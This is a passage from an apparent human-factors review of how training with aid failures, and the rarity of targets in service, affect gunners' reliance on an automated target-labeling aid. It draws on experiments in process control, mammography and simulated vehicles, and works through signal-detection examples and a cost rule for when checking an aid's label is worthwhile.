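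q × s × L > C

Suppose 10 percent of "hostile" labels are wrong, a look through the daylight camera reveals four errors in five, and engaging a non-target does 100 units of harm. Checking a label then prevents an average of 8 units of harm. If the delay has a 2 percent chance of causing an equally bad loss, it adds an average of 2 units, so the gunner should check. If only 1 percent of such labels are wrong, checking prevents only 0.8 units, so the gunner should act on the label. Under a verification score that requires a full check of every label, the gunner would lose points for this sensible decision. The instructor has to set the necessary checks separately for each kind of contact, since a label on a vehicle in the open may need none and the same label on a shape behind a hedge may need two.

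### Practice with missed faults

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing an aid's failures adds anything to a warning about them. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure for detecting faults. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned all of them that it might fail and told them to cross-check it.

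Training then included ten faults. For one group, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten correctly. For the other, it missed two and diagnosed the remaining eight correctly. To make sure these students noticed the two failures, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each of three 20-minute units.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. A student made an omission error by not reacting to a fault the aid had missed before a reading passed the outer limit of its range, and a commission error by sending the wrong repair order the aid had suggested.

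| | Warned only | Warned, with two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Share of relevant readings opened before a repair order | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The effect on the first missed fault is large. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the analysis omits two of the 23 students without explanation. Even in so small a sample, a difference this size would rarely arise by chance. The evidence on checking is weaker, because the difference in checks per minute was barely significant (F = 4.37, threshold 4.32).

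Practice with faults the aid missed led students to watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, and they caught the first failure. They did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and about three-quarters of all students followed the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the kind of failure practiced, and that training should include failures of each of the aid's functions. For a targeting aid, that means at least unmarked targets and wrong labels.

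The commission errors are weaker support for this conclusion than they look. The wrong diagnosis came last, after the aid had missed two faults for everybody, so the warned-only group had also experienced missed faults by then, and equal error rates cannot show that missed faults in training made no difference. The checks during the first nine faults are better evidence, because the warned-only group had not yet seen the aid fail and the two groups still checked diagnoses to the same extent. The checking score covered all relevant readings, not just the necessary ones, so 60 percent may make the students look more careless than they were. Even so, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it.

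The second missed fault matters just as much for test design. Among the students who had only been warned, omission errors fell from 80 to 22 percent between the first missed fault and the second, with no further instruction. Experiencing one failure had taught them nearly as much as the training had taught the others. Pooling the two missed faults would have given omission error rates of about 53 percent in the warned-only group and 18 percent in the practiced group, reducing the apparent benefit of the training from 62 percentage points to 34. An instructor who gave the same operators a test with failures before and after a course could easily credit the course with an improvement that came from the first test.

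### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had already run the reverse experiment in 2006, which Bahner and colleagues summarize. The aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training, while a control group again received only a warning. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training cross-checked later ones more thoroughly. They did not check the system more while the aid was silent, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Together, the two experiments suggest that people judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately.

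This is sensible if the two functions differ in reliability, and Bahner and colleagues call it desirable. But it complicates training, because seeing one function fail does not alert trainees to possible failures in the other.

The same three researchers published an experiment with 24 participants in 2008. Practice with rare failures again made checking more complete, though not necessarily enough to remove the risk. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 percent of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

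The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was larger, with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, states that the students had to pass a 45-minute skills test before taking part. The researchers told them all that the aid was reliable but not perfect. Two groups then received 5 correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and the other two received 20. In each pair, one group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

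| | 5 correct diagnoses before the final error | 20 correct diagnoses before the final error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 followed it | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid make one earlier error cut students' commission errors from about 20 percent to 5 percent. Manzey and colleagues report p < .03 from a chi-squared test, but an exact test on the same counts gives about .049, so the evidence is moderate. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which they had not expected. Over the longer session, students who had seen an early error opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others.

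Their trust dropped sharply after the early error and recovered slowly over the following diagnoses, while their checking stayed almost complete throughout. A trust questionnaire at the end of the third block would therefore have suggested that the lesson was wearing off, although the log would have shown that it was not.

The early error was the same kind as the final one and came at most two hours before it, at the start of the test session. The experiment therefore shows that a failure makes people more careful later in the same session, but not that a failure in training still protects them days later.

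A later experiment with 45 people addressed both questions. They trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system with an aid that was fully reliable for some, misdiagnosed faults for others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later they all took a three-hour test in which the aid both misdiagnosed and missed faults. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the groups, wrong diagnoses caused many more operator errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

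Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, holds that people cannot overcome complacency with "simple practice". These experiments support this claim if "simple practice" means hours with an aid that works. Practice with an aid that fails changed behavior in every experiment that tried it, but it never eliminated the errors and mostly affected how people responded to the failure they had seen.

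### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

An operator with a high verification score can still miss the aid's error. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the third block. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

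Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent noticeably more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, probably because the numbers did not fit the diagnosis. Students who followed it spent the same time per reading as before. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were still checking the readings but no longer paying attention to them, like a driver who looks at a junction and fails to see a motorcycle.

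They tested this in the second experiment by stopping the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these 4 said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

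With only eleven errors, the proportions could easily differ in another class. The method is still useful because the three causes require different training. A gunner who never switched to the daylight camera needs to learn when to do so. One who switched but cannot say whether the vehicle had wheels or tracks needs to learn what to look for before pressing the button, and perhaps to say it aloud. One who saw the wheels and still accepted "hostile armored vehicle" relied too much on the label.

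Gaze tracking alone would not distinguish the last two gunners, since both looked at the wheels. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots in a simulator looked at their autopilot's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode. Measuring looking time helps somewhat, but asking a direct question immediately after the decision is better. Gunners will infer from the question that something was probably wrong with the last contact, so an instructor can ask it only once, at the end of the session.

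### Where in the session the errors fall

Trainees can learn different things from two sessions with the same number of aid errors if the errors come at different times. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, examined this with a simulated farm vehicle. Participants kept a marker centered on a screen while a collision avoidance system warned them of deer. They could check the system by holding down the space bar to see through the windscreen, but the marker controls stopped working while they did. The system made at most 11 errors in 240 events over an hour. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. They came throughout the hour, only in the first half, or only in the second half.

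People trusted the system less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. An instructor who puts the failures at the end of a scenario will therefore collect lower ratings of the aid at the debriefing than one who puts the same failures at the beginning. Behavior was less sensitive to single errors. Sanchez found no sudden shift toward checking after each error, except in the group whose aid had been perfect for half an hour, which checked notably more after its first error. He suggests that the other groups did not do the same because they had been suspicious from the start, and many of them were already checking in the first minute.

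Sanchez also made the last error of each session the opposite of the usual kind. People who had encountered only false alarms got a miss, and people who had encountered only misses got a false alarm. Across two experiments, 17 of 140 people (12.1 percent) caught this unfamiliar error, whereas people caught 54 percent of the familiar ones. Each person had only one chance to catch the unfamiliar error, and the 12.1 percent figure pools misses and false alarms, which may differ in difficulty. But the result agrees with the life-support results, which came from a very different task, and suggests that learning what kind of error an aid usually makes can make people worse at catching a different kind.

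An operator whose aid gives only false alarms is right to rely on its silence, but that reliance is no longer calibrated if the failure pattern changes, as it could after a software update or when an enemy finds a new kind of camouflage.

*When Algorithms Err* (2023), an experiment on people who used an algorithm's predictions, found that the timing of the algorithm's errors had no significant effect once users had more control over how to use the advice. A gunner who can only accept or reject a label has little such control, so timing may still matter. Evaluators should therefore put errors at the same points in the session for every group they want to compare.

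### A test that could credit the training

To test whether a course with aid failures works, an instructor should give a comparison group the same briefing, warnings, number of contacts and feedback, but with an aid that makes no errors in practice. Without this group, the instructor cannot separate the effect of seeing the aid fail from the effect of the warning or of more time in the simulator. The comparison group also shows the effect of a warning alone, which was small at the first missed fault in the life-support test.

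The main result should come from the first failure in the test, because after it the comparison group is no longer untrained. That failure should be one that nobody has rehearsed. If the course used tractors that the aid labeled as armored vehicles, the test could begin with a decoy tank or with a real vehicle that the aid leaves unmarked. Half of each group could meet an unfamiliar wrong label first and the other half an unmarked target, which would show whether the training carries over to the kind of failure that the course left out. A familiar failure later in the test could support the smaller but still useful claim that operators learned what the course taught.

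This approach is limited because each operator supplies only one yes-or-no answer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 20 to 5 percent, the evaluators would need about 75 operators in each group. Detecting a fall as large as the one in omission errors, from 80 to 18 percent, would take only about a dozen per group. Most units cannot spare 150 gunners, so the evaluation probably has to pool several classes or units that use the same aid.

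A pretest with aid failures is also a problem because it would train the comparison group. Evaluators can instead pretest gunners without the aid, which measures how well each one recognizes vehicles and shows whether the groups started out equal. Repeating this test at the end separates better recognition from better use of the aid.

The delayed test should use different operators from the immediate test, because taking the immediate test gives operators extra practice. Half of each group could take the test on the last day of the course and the other half a month later. Participants in the 45-person experiment took the test a week after training, while the Berlin students who practiced with missed faults took theirs on the same day.

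Finally, the score has to include correct advice that operators reject. Otherwise, a course that makes gunners suspicious of everything would score well, because they would catch most of the aid's errors. In the following invented example, the aid again gets 180 of 200 labels right.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right labels rejected | 2 of 180 | 30 of 180 |
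| Correct decisions | 182 of 200 | 166 of 200 |

The over-reliance rate fell from 80 to 20 percent, but the gunner now makes nearly twice as many mistakes overall. The course helped if accepting a wrong label is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and otherwise it did harm. The evaluators should decide how bad the two errors are relative to each other before they see the results.

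The life-support experiments provide little evidence about when people wrongly reject an aid's advice. Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly when the aid was right, so they seldom rejected correct advice. The readings in that simulator nearly always show whether a diagnosis is right, but a thermal image of something behind a hedge is often ambiguous, and a gunner who looks longer may end up rejecting a correct label.

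Such a comparison can be run with real operators. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) trained 45 general aviation pilots to diagnose failures in a moving-base flight simulator. One group had no foreknowledge of the failures and no guidance, one had some guidance, and one had foreknowledge and full guidance. Designers of a targeting course face the same choice between telling gunners about a weakness in the aid and letting them encounter it.

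### From engineering students to gunners

The percentages in these experiments do not carry over to gunners. Even within one simulator, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20 to 74 percent, presumably because the procedures differed and some wrong diagnoses were harder to disprove. A unit that found 30 percent in its own test could not use these studies to judge whether that was good.

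Faults in the life-support system also develop slowly enough for an operator to open several readings, whereas a gunner may have only seconds. The experimenters could work out which readings were necessary by analyzing the system, but an instructor needs experts to judge which views of a half-hidden vehicle would settle its identity, and the experts may disagree. The students in the experiments were in no danger, and Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance in real work develops over months or years, which their experiments had to compress into a few hours.

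Some of these findings are likely to apply to gunners. The students knew their task well and had been explicitly warned, yet they followed the aid's wrong advice and made errors that people without an aid mostly avoided. Professionals do this too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which an aid advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, although they could feel from the aircraft's behavior that something did not fit. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do. It also seems plausible that practice would help gunners only with the failure they practiced, because this pattern appeared in the life-support simulator and, in a different form, among drivers of a simulated farm vehicle. No experiment described here has tested this pattern on trained operators who identify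 targets.

It is hard to predict whether experience would make gunners more or less careful. Sanchez compared people with and without experience operating farm vehicles. The farmers were less willing to act on an alarm without looking, even when the system's usual errors were misses and its alarms were nearly always right. They did not report less trust in the system or rate it as less reliable. Sanchez suggests that farmers expect automation to work unless it has broken for good, and know how serious a collision is during the harvest. But he cites a 1996 experiment by Riley in which pilots relied on faulty automation more than students did, on a task of telling letters from numbers where mistakes had minor consequences. Evaluators should therefore recruit their test groups from the units that will use the aid, and give errors in the scenario consequences that those operators care about.

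## Why behavior changes when failures and targets become rare

A gunner who finishes a course with good scores may return to a unit where nearly every contact is harmless and weeks pass without an aid error that anyone notices. The odds that a given label is right then change, even if the software is the same. The gunner also searches differently, loses some of what the course taught, and no longer expects something to go wrong in the next hour. Some of these changes make the gunner less safe, and others are reasonable.

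### The same label at a lower prevalence

The signal detection example shows how far the odds can move. The aid labels 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of non-targets "hostile", the gunner has a d' of 1.5, and missing a target counts as just as bad as engaging a non-target. In training, half the contacts are targets. Suppose that in service only one in twenty is, and that the aid, the images and the gunner's eyesight stay the same.

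| Per 1,000 contacts | Training (50% targets) | Service (5% targets) |
|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" labels that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
| "Not hostile" labels that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 855 of 860 (99.4%) |
| Best criterion after "hostile" | −1.46 | +0.50 |
| Best criterion after "not hostile" | +1.46 | +3.43 |

In service, the odds after a "hostile" label are 95 to 45 against a target, or 2.11. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.11, which is 0.75, by the gunner's d' gives +0.50. In training, the gunner should have accepted a "hostile" label unless the image strongly suggested otherwise, but in service the gunner should accept it only if the image favors a target.

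Both criteria rise by 1.96, so the distance between them, which measures how much the gunner relies on the aid, stays at 2.93. A gunner who keeps the trained criteria in service therefore has the ideal amount of reliance by that measure but still performs badly. The next table compares that gunner with others on the same 1,000 service contacts.

| What the gunner does in service | Targets found (of 50) | Non-targets called hostile | Total errors |
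|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the trained criteria | 46 | 84 | 88 |
| Accepts every label | 45 | 95 | 100 |
| Moves both criteria half as far as needed | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| Uses the best criteria | 27 | 10 | 33 |
| Never calls anything hostile | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With the criteria learned in training, the gunner wrongly calls 84 of every 1,000 contacts hostile, compared with 44 in training, and about 65 percent of the gunner's "hostile" calls are wrong. Accuracy is 91 percent in both settings, so an instructor who tracked only accuracy would see no change.

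In the last row, a gunner who never reports a target makes fewer errors than one who follows the training. This looks absurd because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing a target were 19 times as bad as engaging a non-target, the trained criteria would be exactly right in service. If engaging a non-target were four times as bad as missing a target, the best criterion after "hostile" would go from −0.54 in training to +1.42 in service, and the gunner should accept only about a quarter of the aid's correct "hostile" labels. An instructor therefore cannot say how a gunner should behave on patrol without first deciding how bad each error is.

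The half-adjusted row is based on Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who moved their criteria only about half as far as they should have in response to an aid's judgment. People may not adjust to a change in prevalence by the same fraction. Prevalence varies during service, and gunners have some information about it. A crew that hears of an enemy column crossing a nearby river should move back toward the criteria it learned in training, but should not do so when it is guarding a supply road the next week.

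### Searching for things that are seldom there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an aid. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarizes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target that was present on 50, 10 or 1 percent of trials. They missed 7, 16 and 30 percent of the targets, respectively. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and many laboratories have reproduced it.

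One early explanation was that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. These slips explain only part of the effect, since people still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even after researchers remove the slips from the data. Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that searchers give up on a display sooner and want more evidence before they say "target". Eye tracking supports the earlier quitting, because at low prevalence people make fewer eye movements and more often never look directly at the target. Signal detection analyses support the stricter criterion for saying "target".

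A gunner who stops scanning the treeline too soon never sees the vehicle, so a more lenient criterion for calling something a target would not help. A gunner who looked at the vehicle and dismissed it may need only a reminder of the consequences of a miss. Both gunners make the same final decision, so an instructor needs the gaze record or the zoom log to know which remedy applies.

The best evidence that experts show this effect at work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. Fourteen radiologists shared the reading, and none reported recognizing an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six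 of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. False positives were less common in the clinic, at 20 percent of healthy cases compared with 27 percent in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

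The criterion (c) calculated from these four rates is −0.28 in the laboratory and +0.16 in the clinic, a shift in the expected direction. Sensitivity (d') also seems to fall, from 1.79 to 1.37, but with so few cases a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not affect how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases overall.

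The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. That seems right, but a working clinic may also have more interruptions and more tired readers. They considered a cleaner design impossible because clinicians would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal cases in a laboratory would take too long. Even so, of the studies described here, this one comes closest to the comparison a targeting course needs, in which the same experts judge the same cases in a target-rich session and a target-poor job. Grading these radiologists on the laboratory session alone would have underestimated their miss rate in the clinic by a factor of two and a half.

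### Rare targets and a wrong aid

An aid can protect a searcher from the low-prevalence effect, but mainly when the aid is right. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, untrained people searched mammograms for rare cancers using software that boxed suspicious areas. Correct boxes helped them, but they missed far more cancers when the software boxed the wrong area or failed to box a cancer that was present. Drew and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simpler search for a letter T among Ls, where a wrong box hurt performance more when the T was rare than when it was common. Operators are therefore less likely to find a target that the aid misses in service than the same target in training.

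Kunar's 2022 study tested two ways of presenting the boxes. In each condition of the first experiment, 20 people judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software boxed the cancer correctly in 60 of these, the wrong area in 20 and nothing in 20. It also put a box on 225 of the 900 healthy images. The box therefore enclosed a cancer in 60 of the 305 boxed images, or about one in five, and about one in 35 images without a box contained a cancer.

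When participants could choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them on only 34 percent of trials. In a second experiment the boxes always appeared, either from the start or after the participant had searched the image alone. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms. Both experiments held prevalence at 10 percent, so they don't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks as targets become rarer. Kunar also cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew the software would check it afterwards.

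A second reader is another common safeguard. Kunar and colleagues found that two people reading the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one, but this benefit depends on the two making different mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who sort images of white blood cells to find a rare type, points out that annotators who see a similar share of rare cases can drift the same way, so that combining their answers no longer cancels their errors. Two gunners who trained in the same simulator and then spent the same quiet month on patrol probably face the same risk.

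### What recent experience teaches

A course with aid failures gives the gunner memories of the aid being wrong, and service then adds newer memories in which it seems to be right. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, treat calibration as a matter of ordinary memory. In their computer model, each use of the aid leaves a record of the situation, the choice and the outcome, and the simulated person judges the next case by similar records. Apart from random noise, the strength of a record is

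A = ln(Σ t^(−0.5))

where the sum runs over every occasion on which the person had that experience, and t is how long ago the occasion was. Frequent experiences add more terms to the sum, and old ones shrink.

This rough example leaves out noise and the model's comparison of similar situations. A gunner sees 200 labels in a simulator, 20 of them wrong, and then handles ten labels a day in service without noticing another error. The errors make up 10 percent of the total inside the logarithm at the end of the course and a little under 3 percent after thirty days of service. A simple tally would give 20 in 500, or 4 percent. In this model, the gunner's expectation of error falls faster than the tally justifies.

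The aid may not have improved at all in those thirty days, because an error that nobody notices goes into memory as a success.

Lebiere and colleagues tested the effect of an early run of successes, though they did not simulate months of service. Their simulated operators, modeled on data from 16 people, searched aerial images and could ask for a pointer to the target from one of two sources. An automated assistant answered at once and was right 70 percent of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. When the researchers made the assistant more reliable during the first third of the session, which raised its average to 77 percent, the simulated operators turned to the commander less often. Where the screen showed only how old the data were, the share of trials on which they chose the commander fell from 28 to 16 percent. Much of this drop came on trials where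 the assistant was normally wrong.

The simulated operators' estimate of the assistant's reliability hardly changed, so an instructor who asked only for a percentage would have missed the shift.

The same model gives some support for training with failures. Simulated operators turned to the commander on 49 percent of trials when errors were concentrated in the first third of the session, compared with 40 percent when the same number of errors occurred at random. Errors concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones. If people behave like this, failures in their first hours with an aid affect them more than later ones. Studies with human participants would need to confirm these predictions by Lebiere and colleagues.

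What a gunner learns in service also depends on which errors the aid makes. At 5 percent prevalence, the aid in the worked example produces 95 false "hostile" labels per 1,000 contacts but misses only 5 targets, whereas in training it made 50 errors of each kind. The gunner on patrol sees many errors, nearly all false alarms, and learns to doubt the aid's alerts and to trust it when it gives no alert. The predictive values support both lessons, but the gunner may take them too far, because the few missed targets are also the errors a gunner is least likely to discover.

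If the aid improves until it is right on 98 percent of both targets and non-targets, false alarms fall to 19 per 1,000 contacts and missed targets fall to 1. At ten contacts a day, the gunner would encounter a target the aid had missed about once every hundred days, and might not recognize it.

Research on other automated systems is consistent with this. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with the least reliable automation they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand. An unreliable training aid may therefore make operators more watchful, but still less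 watchful than they would be without an aid.

### Knowing that something will go wrong

Trainees also know what a simulator is for. Gunners in a session meant to measure reliance can be fairly sure that the aid will make mistakes, so they will look for them.

Airline training that uses predictable emergencies can hide how poorly pilots respond to unfamiliar ones. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a test that the NASA psychologist Steve Casner ran with Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator and gave them emergencies as pilots normally practice them. All 18 responded correctly. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Casner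 describes the usual drills as "predictable exercises in which people know exactly what's coming and when".

The release doesn't report how many pilots made errors in the unfamiliar versions, or how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from not recognizing an emergency that looked different. Geven stresses recognition, which he says pilots have to learn, while Williams notes how hard it is to stay calm and focused. Both explanations matter for targeting courses. A gunner who has practiced on twenty tractors that the aid labeled as armored vehicles expects errors and knows what they look like. On patrol, the same gunner may neither expect an error nor recognize one when the aid mislabels an ambulance.

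*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose automated steering fails without warning, notes that researchers need many repetitions for a reliable measurement, but that participants who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become highly practiced at them. The response to the twentieth failure in a session therefore measures something different from the response to the first. An instructor likewise needs many aid errors to measure an over-reliance rate precisely, but each additional error makes the session less like service.

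### Experiments that changed the rate

A study could measure how much of a trained skill operators keep by training them on a targeting aid that fails often, then testing them with one that fails about as rarely as it does in the field. A brief search found no study that did this, though one may exist. Two experiments did part of it.

Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, trained ten pilots at one failure rate and tested them at another. The pilots landed a simulated spacecraft at NASA's Ames Research Center, flying half of the test landings by hand and half with an autopilot. They had to spot two kinds of fault, a thruster stuck on and noisy radar readings. During training, faults occurred on half of the landings and the pilots received feedback. In the test, five pilots had faults on 8 of 32 landings, and the other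 five had them on 24.

Pilots who encountered more faults were better at telling a faulty landing from a normal one (higher d', p = .048), but the two groups' criteria did not differ detectably (p = .84). By contrast, the low-prevalence effect usually involves a shift in the criterion.

That deserves little weight, because each pilot in the low-frequency group met only four faults in each flying mode. With so few faults, one more miss changes a pilot's score a good deal, and under the usual correction even a pilot who caught all four scores 87.5 percent. The article gives the group's hit rate as 87.5 percent in one place and as 83 and 78 percent for the two flying modes in another, probably because only the second pair of figures is corrected.

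The automation in this experiment never made an error. The "failures" were spacecraft faults, which correspond to targets in a gunner's task, so the study varied something like target prevalence and provides little evidence about how people respond when an aid's own errors become rare. A fault on every fourth landing is also far more frequent than faults in service. Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at both high and low failure frequencies, but suggest that researchers studying other influences can use a single frequency, preferably a high one. For a unit deciding whether its gunners are ready, testing at both frequencies is much better.

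von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, examined a different way in which rarity can upset reliance, through the data that developers use to build the aid. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide from a list of symptoms whether an invented patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two versions of a diagnostic aid. The developers had built one on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90 percent of the cases were dengue, although the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. The study used the two-step protocol, so participants answered before they saw the advice.

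| | Aid built on balanced data | Aid built mostly on dengue cases |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Participants mostly stopped following the dengue-heavy aid and lost the benefit of its correct advice. They also seem to have absorbed its bias, becoming slightly more likely over the session to choose dengue before they saw its advice, although this analysis was exploratory.

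von Felten and colleagues showed participants advice that was right exactly half the time with both versions, so that the two would be comparable. No army would field an aid that poor, and the size of the under-reliance probably owes something to it. The study also didn't make failures rare. It does suggest what might happen with a targeting aid whose developers used mostly images of enemy vehicles, because such an aid could tend to say "hostile" on a road full of farm traffic. Gunners might then reject its "hostile" labels wholesale, including the few that matter. That would be under-reliance, whereas the usual worry about quiet service is complacency.

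### When checking less is right

Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most natural circumstances, since it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting something that almost never happens. The worked example supports this. At 5 percent prevalence, when both kinds of error count equally, the best possible gunner misses 23 of 50 targets, far more than in training, but makes fewer errors overall than anyone else in the table. A rise in misses or a drop in checking can therefore be judged only by comparing it with what the gunner ought to be doing.

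The earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when q × s × L > C needs one addition, because a check can also introduce an error. As before, q is the chance the label is wrong, s the chance that a check reveals the error, L the harm of acting on a wrong label and C the harm of the delay. Let f be the chance that a check leads the gunner to reject a correct label, and M the harm of rejecting it.

A gunner who acts without checking has an expected loss of q × L. A gunner who checks first has an expected loss of

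q × (1 − s) × L + (1 − q) × f × M + C

The first term covers errors that the check fails to reveal, and the second covers correct labels that the gunner wrongly rejects. Checking is better when this total is less than q × L, which rearranges to

q × s × L > C + (1 − q) × f × M

and, solved for q, to

q > (C + f × M) / (s × L + f × M)

With the earlier numbers (s = 0.8, L = 100, C = 2), and if checks never overturn correct labels, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5 percent of labels are wrong. If checks also overturn 2 percent of correct labels, and each such error does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 4.9 percent. An imperfect check is not worthwhile when failures are rare, because nearly every label it could change is already correct.

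The next table applies the rule to each kind of label. The last two rows use the improved aid, which is right on 98 percent of both targets and non-targets.

| Situation | Chance the label is wrong | Harm prevented by a check | Cost of a check | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, "hostile" | 10% | 8.0 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Training, "not hostile" | 10% | 8.0 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Service, "hostile" | 68% | 54.3 | 2.6 | Yes |
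| Service, "not hostile" | 0.6% | 0.5 | 4.0 | No |
| Service with better aid, "hostile" | 28% | 22.4 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Service with better aid, "not hostile" | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.0 | No |

The gunner should check everything in training, but in service should stop rechecking targets labeled "harmless" and keep checking those labeled "hostile", where a check is worth more than it was in the simulator. This holds even though the better aid makes only a fifth as many errors. A gunner whose checks fall off evenly across both labels has not adapted sensibly, whatever the total number of checks.

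Whether a "not hostile" label is worth checking depends heavily on the harm of a miss. If acting on a wrong "not hostile" label were ten times as bad, because the missed vehicle could destroy the whole platoon, a check in service with the original aid would just be worth making. It would prevent about 4.7 units of harm, against a burden of 4.0 units for the check itself. Evans and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where people's usual response to rarity may not suit a task in which misses matter so much.

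The rule also depends on whose interests it counts. A tired gunner may count the effort of switching cameras, and by that measure may be right to stop. The unit and the people in front of the gun weigh the consequences differently, and the instructor should use their weighting.

Common definitions of complacency broadly fit the rule. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most require an operator who monitors automation, monitoring that falls below some normative rate, and a resulting performance failure. The last condition is awkward for an instructor because a gunner who skips worthwhile checks is complacent from the first skipped check, even if the aid happens to be right for the next month. Failures are so rare that waiting for one could take longer than the gunner's tour. An instructor can observe much sooner how often the gunner checks contacts worth checking.

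The same reasoning applies to giving up a search early. Searching a treeline for another ten seconds is justified when the chance that an undetected vehicle is there, times the chance of finding it, times the harm of missing it, exceeds what is lost by spending the time there. On an empty road far from the front, a short look may be enough.

The calculation has a serious gap because it assumes q is known. The aid can get worse in service, and a gunner who never checks has no way to find out. An enemy who learns that gunners ignore unmarked ground will also try to put vehicles where the aid doesn't mark them, which raises q where checks have stopped.

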